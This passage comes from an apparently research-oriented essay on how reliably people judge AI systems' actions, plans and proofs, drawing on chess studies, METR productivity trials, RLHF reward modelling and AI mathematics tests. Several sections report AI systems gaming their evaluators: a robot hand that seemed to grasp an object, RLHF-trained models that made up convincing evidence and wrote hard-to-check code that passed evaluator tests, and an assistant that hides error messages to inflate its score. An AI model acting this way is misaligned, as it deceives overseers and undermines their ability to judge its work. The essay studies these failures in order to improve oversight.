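These findings apply most directly to supervisors who give action labels. People who rate or compare behaviour have an easier job in one respect, since they do not have to think of an action themselves. Kahneman and Klein point out that the best chess players see patterns that other grandmasters miss, yet weaker players can recognise that an idea based on those patterns is sound when someone leads them through it. They also give the example of a word puzzle in which few people quickly think of the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it.

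Bilalić and colleagues found something similar when they showed both solutions to 12 other experts, who thought the shorter mate was easy. These experts guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find it, but the true figures were 18% and 0%. Someone comparing two clips of a robot may therefore recognise a better action that they would never have thought of. The guesses also suggest that experts who have seen the right answer are poor judges of whether other competent people would find it, which could matter when a developer chooses evaluators.

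Experts can also think of the right answer and reject it. In their third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tested 12 players who specialised in a particular line of play. They all knew a standard plan for it, and knew that the plan fails when a certain bishop stands on a certain square. In the critical position the bishop stood there, but another change made the plan good again. Only four players, all grandmasters, chose it. Most of the others thought of the plan but judged it to be bad. If an AI system had proposed the move, they might well have marked it as a mistake. This is the most relevant of the chess results for evaluators, because the players failed at judging an option rather than finding one, but it comes from a single difficult position.

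The learner's own action can also bias the person judging it. Kahneman and Klein describe the anchoring effect, which shifts people's estimates towards a number they have just seen. If one group first considers whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another considers the same question with $30,000, their estimates of the average price may differ by as much as $35,000. People who show the effect confidently deny that the number influenced them. A supervisor who watches a robot turn ten degrees and must say how far it should have turned may stay too close to ten, especially with no experience to suggest a different figure.

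Diagnosis from written cases is probably the closest of these tasks to evaluation, since the physician reads about a situation and gives a verdict without acting on it. But the physician judges a patient's condition, not another doctor's treatment. Written cases may also overstate how well experts perform. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

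Asking more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. On familiar kinds of cases, much of their error seems to be random. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein discuss, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, and fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgements they were based on, because they applied the same rules consistently. In the first chess experiment, by contrast, 20 of the 22 masters and candidate masters chose the same inferior solution. A majority vote among them would have picked that solution, while any of the six grandmasters would have found the better one.

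## Judging a plan or an output by reading it and by using it

The chess specialists who rejected a good plan might have changed their minds if they had played it out. Many evaluators of AI systems now judge whole plans and finished pieces of work, and they can often try these out before giving a verdict instead of only reading them. Observational evaluation means judging behaviour only by watching or reading it. Hands-on evaluation means judging it after doing the task, controlling the system (as a robot's supervisor does when taking over) or using what the system produced.

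Suppose an AI system writes instructions for moving a small company's accounts to new software. A reader can check that the steps come in a sensible order. Someone who follows the instructions finds out whether the accounts still balance afterwards. They might also discover that one step takes two days because a person has to match every invoice by hand, or that the new software rejects the company's date format. A reader could foresee these problems only with a good knowledge of both programs and of the company's habits. Trying the instructions should therefore help most when the evaluator has little experience of the situation.

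### Research ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts judge research ideas on paper. In an earlier study, 79 researchers had rated written proposals for experiments with language models. Human experts had written some of the proposals, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one proposal without knowing whether a human or the AI had written it. Humans had written 19 of these proposals and the AI had written 24. The researchers chose their topics, but Si and colleagues picked the proposals at random. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results.

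A panel of 58 experts then rated the projects, also without knowing who had proposed them. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas when evaluators read them, but their scores fell significantly more once someone had carried the ideas out. The human ideas then scored higher, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance.

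Carrying out the ideas revealed problems that the first reviewers had missed or could not have known about. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. One method needed a great deal of computing, and another did little better than a basic prompt. The first reviewers had often assumed that the experiments would succeed and rated the ideas on that basis.

Poorer execution probably doesn't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further than those of the human ideas. Researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, but the second panel rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and on how closely the projects followed the proposals. In six AI projects, researchers had replaced a planned study of human judgements with an automatic one to save time and money. This made the work less impressive, but leaving out those six projects did not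 change the result. The first reviewers therefore probably overrated the AI ideas, and the error was largely systematic.

Within each group, the first ratings barely predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, although a moderate relationship could go undetected in groups this small.

The second panel's members read the papers and had access to the code, spending about 53 minutes on each review, but they did not run anything, so their evaluation was still observational. Unlike the first panel, they had results to read. An evaluator may therefore not need to try an output personally, provided that someone does and reports honestly what happened. The second ratings are still opinions, though. Novelty scores for the AI ideas fell by a point even though an experiment cannot make an idea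 less original, so disappointing results may have influenced the reviewers' other scores. A finished paper may also make it easier to see how much an idea resembles earlier work.

### Language models in use

Developers usually test language models on fixed questions, with nobody using the answers. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) introduced HALIE, a framework for testing models while people work with them. According to the survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023), HALIE adds to ordinary tests by recording the process, such as the edits a user makes, asking the users themselves for ratings, and measuring things such as enjoyment as well as quality. In 1,015 recorded sessions across five tasks, the model that did worst on the fixed tests sometimes did as well as the others, or better, when people used it. CheckMate, a platform described in *Evaluating Language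 Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), applied the same approach to mathematical proofs by having people work through a problem with a model and rate each of its replies.

Those models are long out of date, but high test scores still do not guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

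*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on reading versus use. In the study, 126 people answered 300 mathematics and trivia questions using a calculator or a web search, with at most three minutes per question. Language models had written two step-by-step plans for each question. Participants first said which plan they thought would help more, then followed one chosen at random.

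To compare the plans fairly, Balepur and colleagues had to allow for differences in skill. They used a model from educational testing:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how strongly success depends on skill. If γ is 1 and θ is 0.5, a plan that lowers β from 1 to 0 raises the chance of a right answer from 38% to 62%. They estimated β from people's speed and accuracy, and counted the plan with the lower β as more helpful.

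The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Guessing would give 50%. Six reward models, which predict people's ratings, scored between 51% and 60%.

These figures may make people's judgement look worse than it is. Each plan had only about seven users, so chance must sometimes have made the worse plan look better. Nobody can reliably pick the better of two plans that are about equally good, either. Balepur and colleagues also checked whether people did better when they happened to get the plan they had chosen. They rarely did, which rules out the explanation that people knew which plan suited them and the group average hid this, but many pairs of plans may still have been close in quality.

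In some pairs, one plan clearly worked better than the other. One trivia question required finding the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. People preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one user tried it, the search engine returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who followed it got the answer. In a question about basketball scores, most people preferred a plan that worked with totals for all the games, which is how people usually learn to do such sums. Only 30% of those who followed it were right first time, compared with 100% for the plan that worked game by game. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people preferred the worse method because it was familiar. If so, evaluators may also mark down an AI system's unfamiliar methods even when they work better.

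Checking each step would not have solved the problem, because a plan with valid steps can still be easy to carry out wrongly. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans. In most of them, the steps were valid, but the user, or an AI agent following the same plan, had carried them out badly.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Balepur and colleagues measured how well each plan worked, but did not ask people to judge the plans again after using them. A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows that people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about its effect (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed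 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

They expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for that.

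The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they used AI, so they were not poor judges of time in general. They also recorded the times used in the analysis themselves. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, and tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so a 19% difference would not stand out without averaging over many tasks. Some programmers found that working with AI took less effort and may have mistaken this for speed, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown.

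They also rejected more than half of the code the AI suggested. By using the tool, they could apparently tell that a particular piece of code was not good enough, but not how much time they were losing overall.

### How much faster AI makes people now

The slowdown occurred in early 2025, in large projects that the programmers already knew well, and it does not describe current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment by the same team, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

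METR thinks the real gains were probably larger (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants used AI on the same task, which was to make a model-training program run faster. People assigned the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two AI models, so it did not measure the gain over working without AI.

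METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how fast a whole company was improving its models, rather than how fast any one programmer worked. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis.

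Programmers who now say that AI makes them faster are therefore probably right, but they may still be wrong about how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR looked more closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

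Even an accurate sense of speed can mislead, because people change what they work on. In a separate note, METR (2026) argues that one should expect

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

where the old tasks are those a person did before AI was available and the new tasks are those they do now. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken eight by hand. That is eight times faster, but without AI the researcher would never have spent a day on the chart. Someone who judges AI by the work they now do with it will tend to overestimate its value.

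### What trying it out can correct

Hands-on evaluation is best at correcting wrong predictions about effects that are immediate and easy to observe, such as whether a search finds the right page or a method beats a simple alternative. In Lang and Forré's formula, it corrects the evaluator's beliefs about the features of an outcome, but it does much less to correct how much they value those features. A manager who ran the new railway timetable for a month would know how many villagers it stranded, but would still have to decide whether the extra freight justified stranding them.

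Using an output also leaves errors about anything the user does not experience. In the METR trial, for example, nobody could experience doing the same task without AI. The output may also cause problems for other people that the user does not see. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. The data do not prove AI was the cause, but a developer who felt more productive might not notice the extra work for colleagues.

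Rare failures are easy to miss too. If a program fails once in 1,000 uses, someone who tries it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it fail. They would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance. A person usually cannot try a program that many times, though automatic tests can.

The cost of trying out a plan or output varies widely. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on their user study, less than a dollar for each of the 4,388 times someone followed a plan. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for an average project before computing costs, compared with $50 for a review. At that price, a developer could try only a small sample of what an AI system proposes. Comparisons between aided and unaided work may also get more expensive as AI improves, because the unaided work will take longer relative to the aided work. Some outcomes also appear too late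 to help evaluators, such as a software fault that emerges months after approval.

Danger limits testing more strictly than cost does, because even a single trial may be too risky. A person can safely test a plan for answering a trivia question, but not a plan for shutting down a chemical plant, unless there is a realistic simulator. Flying close to a tree trunk is a bad way for the drone pilot to gain experience, because the drone could crash.

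## What training does with unreliable judgements

When trying out an output is too expensive or dangerous, developers have to train AI systems on judgements that people made by watching or reading. They also have far fewer judgements than training needs. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot practised for about 70 hours to learn a backflip, while a person made only about 900 comparisons. For nearly all of that practice, the robot learned only from the reward model's predictions of what people would say. Errors in people's judgements therefore reach the AI system through the reward model, which may average them out or extend them to behaviour nobody has judged.

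### How comparisons become a reward

Christiano and colleagues based their reward model on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns comparisons into scores. Without their allowance for blind guessing, it is

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are again the predicted total rewards for the two clips. As with chess ratings, only the difference between them matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which means minimising

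loss = −Σ log P(answer the person gave)

Solving the formula for the difference in reward gives

r₁ − r₂ = ln(share who prefer clip 1 / share who prefer clip 2)

If 90% of answers favour the better clip, the difference in learned reward between the two clips is 2.2. If the behaviour is unfamiliar and only 60% of answers favour the better clip, the difference is 0.4. The order is still right, but the difference is about a fifth as large, even though it matters just as much. If most people make the same mistake and 90% prefer the worse clip, the difference is −2.2.

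Evaluators could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they could not compare them, which removed the pair from the data. When an evaluator admits to not understanding a behaviour, the reward model therefore gets no data from that comparison and has to extrapolate from other clips.

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The learner acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the model predicts.
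2. The system picks pairs of clips from the learner's behaviour and shows them to a person.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

As the predicted reward rises, the learner adopts behaviour that was not in the early comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting answers throughout training improved performance and kept the learner from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But new answers can only correct weaknesses that people notice. If the evaluators overrate the new behaviour too, their answers confirm the error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, uses the same formula and cautions that ignoring people's systematic biases can produce poor estimates of their preferences.

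### Selection favours what evaluators misjudge

Random errors average out over repeated labels, but they can still do harm when training selects whatever scores highest. Suppose ten behaviours all have a true value of 0, and an evaluator scores each once, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero. The highest of the ten scores averages about 0.31 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and about 1.54 if the standard deviation is 1.0. The highest score is almost always too high, even though the evaluator has no bias for or against any behaviour.

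Now suppose five of the behaviours are familiar, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and five are unfamiliar, with a standard deviation of 1.0. An unfamiliar behaviour wins about 92% of the time, even though all ten are equally good. Selection from a mixed pool therefore favours the behaviours that evaluators understand least.

So far the choice does no harm, because every behaviour is worth the same. But suppose the pool contains one familiar behaviour that is really worth 1 and ten unfamiliar ones worth 0. The good behaviour then gets the highest score only about one time in five. Trying more behaviours makes this worse, and a learner that practises for 70 hours can try a great many. The highest score among 1,000 worthless unfamiliar behaviours averages 3.24.

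The problem could be smaller in real training than in this example. A reward model combines many answers about similar behaviour, which reduces random error where there are enough of them. People may also mark down unfamiliar behaviour, as they may have done with the unfamiliar plans for answering questions in Balepur and colleagues' study. If they disliked unfamiliar behaviour strongly enough, the effect would reverse, and training would miss good behaviour that people do not recognise.

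### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI reported an early case of a learner benefiting from its evaluators' errors, in which a simulated robot hand seemed to grasp an object but was only in front of it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

The evaluators' mistake was probably harmless at first, when the robot rarely put its hand in that position. Training made the position common because evaluators judged it favourably. The fix depended on someone noticing the trick and knowing what information was missing. OpenAI warned more generally that the method works only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct, so someone who does not understand the task well may give less helpful feedback.

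### Language models that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes people worse at judging the result. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure described above. They used two tasks:

- **Questions about a long text.** A model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
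- **Programming problems.** A model wrote a program, and 10 students with experience of the programming language Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on test cases of their own.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on general comparisons of chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

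In all three setups, evaluators approved of the model's work more often after training, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows the evaluators' results before and after the model's training.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
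| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setup, people ended up doing worse than chance. Less effort does not explain the decline, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so evaluators relied on tests. Its wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

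Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actually being correct. These models were right more often than the models trained on imperfect rewards, and they misled people far less when they were wrong.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the earlier paper's evidence. They found that the reward models for the questions never saw the passage, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The learner saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases lacked enough information to answer. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, the learner picked the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

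They then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the same text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code. But in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

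That version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that cutting texts short is common in popular training software and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect, at least for the questions. It does not change the human results, because people did accept more wrong answers from these models. A reward model without access to the passage is also a reasonable, if extreme, stand-in for an evaluator who cannot tell whether an answer is true. Training can then improve only how convincing the answer sounds. When the reward model had the passage, correct answers were rewarded.

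Neither study varied the evaluators' experience. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes, so the people answering questions in three minutes were mainly short of time. An evaluator who lacks experience might be just as easy to mislead, but more time might not help them.

### Estimating who is reliable where

The standard formula treats every answer as equally reliable. A developer who knew how large the errors were in each state could correct for them. Suppose the true values of behaviours vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of a behaviour's value is then 96% of its score if the error has a standard deviation of 0.2, but 50% if it has a standard deviation of 1.0. The behaviour with the highest corrected estimate would, on average, be as good as estimated. But it is hard to find out how large the errors are without knowing the right answers.

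Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this by comparing people with one another. Their method learns from demonstrations and needs a record of who gave each one. It describes each state by the skills it requires and each person by their level in those skills. Together, these give an expertise level ρ, between 0 and 1, for each person in each state. The person chooses action a with probability

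ρ × π*(a) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

where π*(a) is the probability of that action under the best policy. If one of five actions is right, someone with ρ = 0.5 chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The software estimates the best policy and everyone's expertise together.

More than one explanation may fit the same data. If everyone turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, left may always be correct and everyone's expertise ρ may be 0.4, or everyone may be a perfect expert and the best policy may be that same mix. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy can be recovered if the software is given the skills each state requires, and if the states overlap enough in those skills that a person's expertise in some states limits what it can be in others.

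The proof also assumes that everyone visits every state at least occasionally, but people avoid some states entirely. In the model, people without expertise act at random, so the right action is still the most common one. But if a whole group makes the same mistake, the software will treat the mistake as the best policy and the group as experts.

Letting expertise vary by state helped in only one of the four experiments, a simulation with three demonstrators. Each was expert at one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The learner scored 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator, because it had learned which demonstrator to copy in each task. In the experiments with human data, a single level of expertise per person worked just as well.

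### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues model a person who sees an observation o, such as an installation log, and considers several explanations for it. The person's score is an average over these:

score(o) = Σ probability the person gives to a course of events × its value

Suppose a working installation is worth 10 to the user and a failed one −5. If the log shows no errors, the user thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, and rates it 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. A software assistant whose installation has failed therefore gets −5 if it leaves the error message visible and 7 if it hides the message.

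If the observation depends only on what happened and not on chance, training on such scores can go wrong in two ways. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy which is best by the person's scores but not in reality must show at least one of them, compared with a policy that really is best:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy looks better because the person overestimates it more, as when the assistant hides errors.
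- **Overjustification.** The policy gives up real value so that the person underestimates it less. For example, a sceptical user may take a silent log to mean that the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant fills the log with details the user would rather not read.

To correct for this, the developer has to know the person's beliefs, meaning the probability they give to each course of events after each possible observation. Even that may not be enough, because the answers depend only on the product B·G, where G lists the true values and B the person's beliefs. A change G′ to the values leaves the answers unchanged if B·G′ = 0. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so no number of answers can show how the user values the two cases separately. The answers reveal the objective only when no such change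 is possible, other than adding a constant to every value.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases in which they knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. It led to the best behaviour in three of them, though in one of the three this was luck, while standard training did so in none. They also prove that when the evaluator's answers determine the objective, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

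Nobody could list a person's beliefs about every course of events in a realistic task, so Lang and Forré work with beliefs about features, whose values add up to the score. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 to a program they consider valid and −5 to a similar one in which they notice a security flaw. The flaw must then be worth −10 to them. If the developer knows that the evaluator missed the same flaw in the first program, the developer can correct that program's score to 5 − 10 = −5. But if the evaluator never notices a flaw, their scores are equally consistent with an objective that rewards flaws and one that penalises them.

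For this to work in general, the developer has to know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each was really present, and how strongly the evaluator believed it was. The evaluator's beliefs must also be varied enough that the developer can express every possible combination of features as a weighted sum of them. These conditions are hard to meet in an unfamiliar state, because someone has to know about the flaw that the evaluator missed. The method also requires each feature to have a fixed worth, so it would not help the railway manager, who has no settled view of what each feature is worth.

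Lang and Forré prove that the developer can use a broader description of the evaluator instead of an exact one, provided that it allows every combination of objective and feedback that the exact one allows, and that the feedback still determines a single objective. They suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a very capable AI model that is prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. They have not tested this, and they point out that a model may imitate what a person says without representing that person's beliefs internally.

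### When a reward model is better than its evaluators

A reward model can be more accurate than the people who supplied its labels, because it does not simply repeat them. One reason is that it judges consistently, which is also why Goldberg's simple models did better than the clinicians they were based on. Combining several people's judgements can help further if they make different mistakes, as in Beliaev and colleagues' simulation. A reward model may also extend good judgements of easy cases to hard ones, if the same features make behaviour good in both. OpenAI found that learners sometimes did better with human feedback than with a game's own reward, because people gave more useful guidance along the way.

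These benefits depend on people's errors being mostly random or differing from person to person, and on the reward model having the information it needs to tell good behaviour from bad. When those conditions fail, a reward model that predicts people accurately will also copy their mistakes. The six reward models in Balepur and colleagues' study were about as poor as people at picking the more helpful plan. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, an evaluator's verdict correlated at 0.63 with another evaluator's verdict, at 0.59 with whether the program passed the two easiest tests, and at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. The two-test rule therefore predicted evaluators quite well, and training on it produced programs that fooled them more often.

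A reward model that is right on average can still mislead a learner that searches for high rewards. Suppose the model is more accurate than any single person but badly overrates one behaviour in 100. If the learner tries 500 different behaviours, the chance that at least one is overrated is more than 99%, and training will favour that one. New comparisons can correct the reward model if people recognise the behaviour as bad when they see it. With the robot hand, people could not recognise the failure until OpenAI added the white lines.

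## People judging agents that go beyond human practice

The people who misjudged the robot hand knew what a grasp looks like, and clearer pictures were enough to correct their mistake. Some AI systems now do things that no person has done, and evaluators may not know what good behaviour looks like in those cases. They can then reject good behaviour because it looks strange, or accept bad behaviour because it looks right.

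### Good work that looked wrong

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when professionals usually play on the third or fourth. One commentator, a professional of the highest rank, called it a very strange move, and the other thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a person choosing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match 4–1. Professionals came to admire the move.

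A win does not prove that any single move was good, and the commentators, reacting live, had little time to analyse. But people who rate an agent's actions one at a time are often in the same position. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on professionals' first reactions to single moves, AlphaGo would probably have learned not to play move 37. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but it then played against itself and learned from who won, so its later training did not depend on anyone's opinion of a move.

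Experts can also be wrong when they have plenty of time. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The physicists who contributed the problems also supplied the answers, commonly by changing some parameters in a calculation from one of their own recent papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. Chandra and colleagues looked more closely, consulted the contributors, and found subtle errors in the contributors' solutions. After the contributors corrected these errors, Astra's answers to those problems all proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

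These physicists were working in their own specialities, so the errors probably came from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. The errors were found because each answer was a number that was hard to guess, and two calculations that give different numbers cannot both be right. But a recheck that starts only from disagreements can raise an agent's score but cannot lower it. It also misses any error that the physicist and the agent share, which is possible here because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems. Experts who regraded other physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found broken evaluations.

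Experts sometimes judge unfamiliar approaches favourably. In First Proof, a project that started in February 2026, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 referees graded 39 solutions by four systems without knowing which system had written each one. One system solved a problem about random processes using a different approach from the human proof, and the referees were impressed. On another problem, three referees judged part of a solution to be correct and new, although the system had missed the connection that the human proof depended on.

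These referees had two days together and wrote reports, whereas the Go commentators had to respond immediately. A proof also includes its reasoning, so a referee can check it step by step even if they would never have thought of the argument. The commentators saw only AlphaGo's move, without any explanation.

### Proofs that looked right

The first batch of First Proof, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers published ten problems, gave everyone a week and did not grade the results. Scientific American reported that some solutions that had looked credible came under question almost as soon as the organisers released their own. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had said, based on expert feedback, that six of the company's ten attempts were probably correct. The six included the attempt at problem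 2, which OpenAI now considers incorrect after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians (*First Proof submissions*, 2026).

This is the clearest recorded case of experts approving an AI proof that later turned out to be faulty, though it is a mild one because the approval was informal and provisional. The organisers also had an advantage over reviewers of new mathematics because they already knew how to solve the problem.

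Experts did not always agree about the same batch. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that reviewers judged about five of OpenAI's ten solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia. In *RMA* (2026), a later evaluation of research agents on the same problems, at least three experts reviewed each solution. A solution counted as correct only if all of them accepted it, and as inconclusive if they disagreed. When experts disagree about whether a proof is correct, at least one of them has misjudged it, so a majority vote can hide an error that requiring unanimity would expose.

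In the second batch, seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. A solution with a gap could still pass if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could repair it and that nobody would need to check the repair. Scientific American called this a "somewhat murky threshold", and some solutions fell right on it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that, according to the referees' reports, the AI systems often set out routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. A human author who is careful with the easy steps has usually been careful with the hard ones, so referees who rely on that experience could be misled. In at least one case they were not, and all three referees rejected a solution because it depended on a false claim, to which they found an explicit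 counterexample.

How much a referee's approval is worth also depends on how many of the submitted proofs are correct. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for this. If p is the share of proofs that are correct, a the share of wrong proofs that a checker lets through and b the share of correct proofs that it lets through, then

proofs accepted per correct proof accepted = 1 + (1 − p) × a / (p × b)

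Suppose referees accept 10% of wrong proofs and 95% of correct ones. If half of all submissions are correct, the formula gives 1.11, and about one in ten accepted proofs is wrong. If the problems are harder and only a tenth of submissions are correct, the formula gives 1.95, and nearly half of the accepted proofs are wrong, even though the referees are as accurate as before. Nie and colleagues apply the formula to software that screens proofs before experts see them, and they treat the experts' verdict as final, but the formula holds for any checker, including the experts.

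In the third batch, in October 2026, 30 experts could give an incorrect proof a negative score, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics. A blank page, or a result the system admitted was partial, scored zero. The best of the five systems passed nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra passed seven, and the worst passed none.

Outside such tests, a company may publish proofs that nobody has checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified, according to Liu. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported, and revised another fourteen within days, according to Liu. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure covers only errors found quickly, so it cannot be used to estimate how many there are. The errors are also not clear failures of expert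 judgement, since experts may never have approved the manuscripts.

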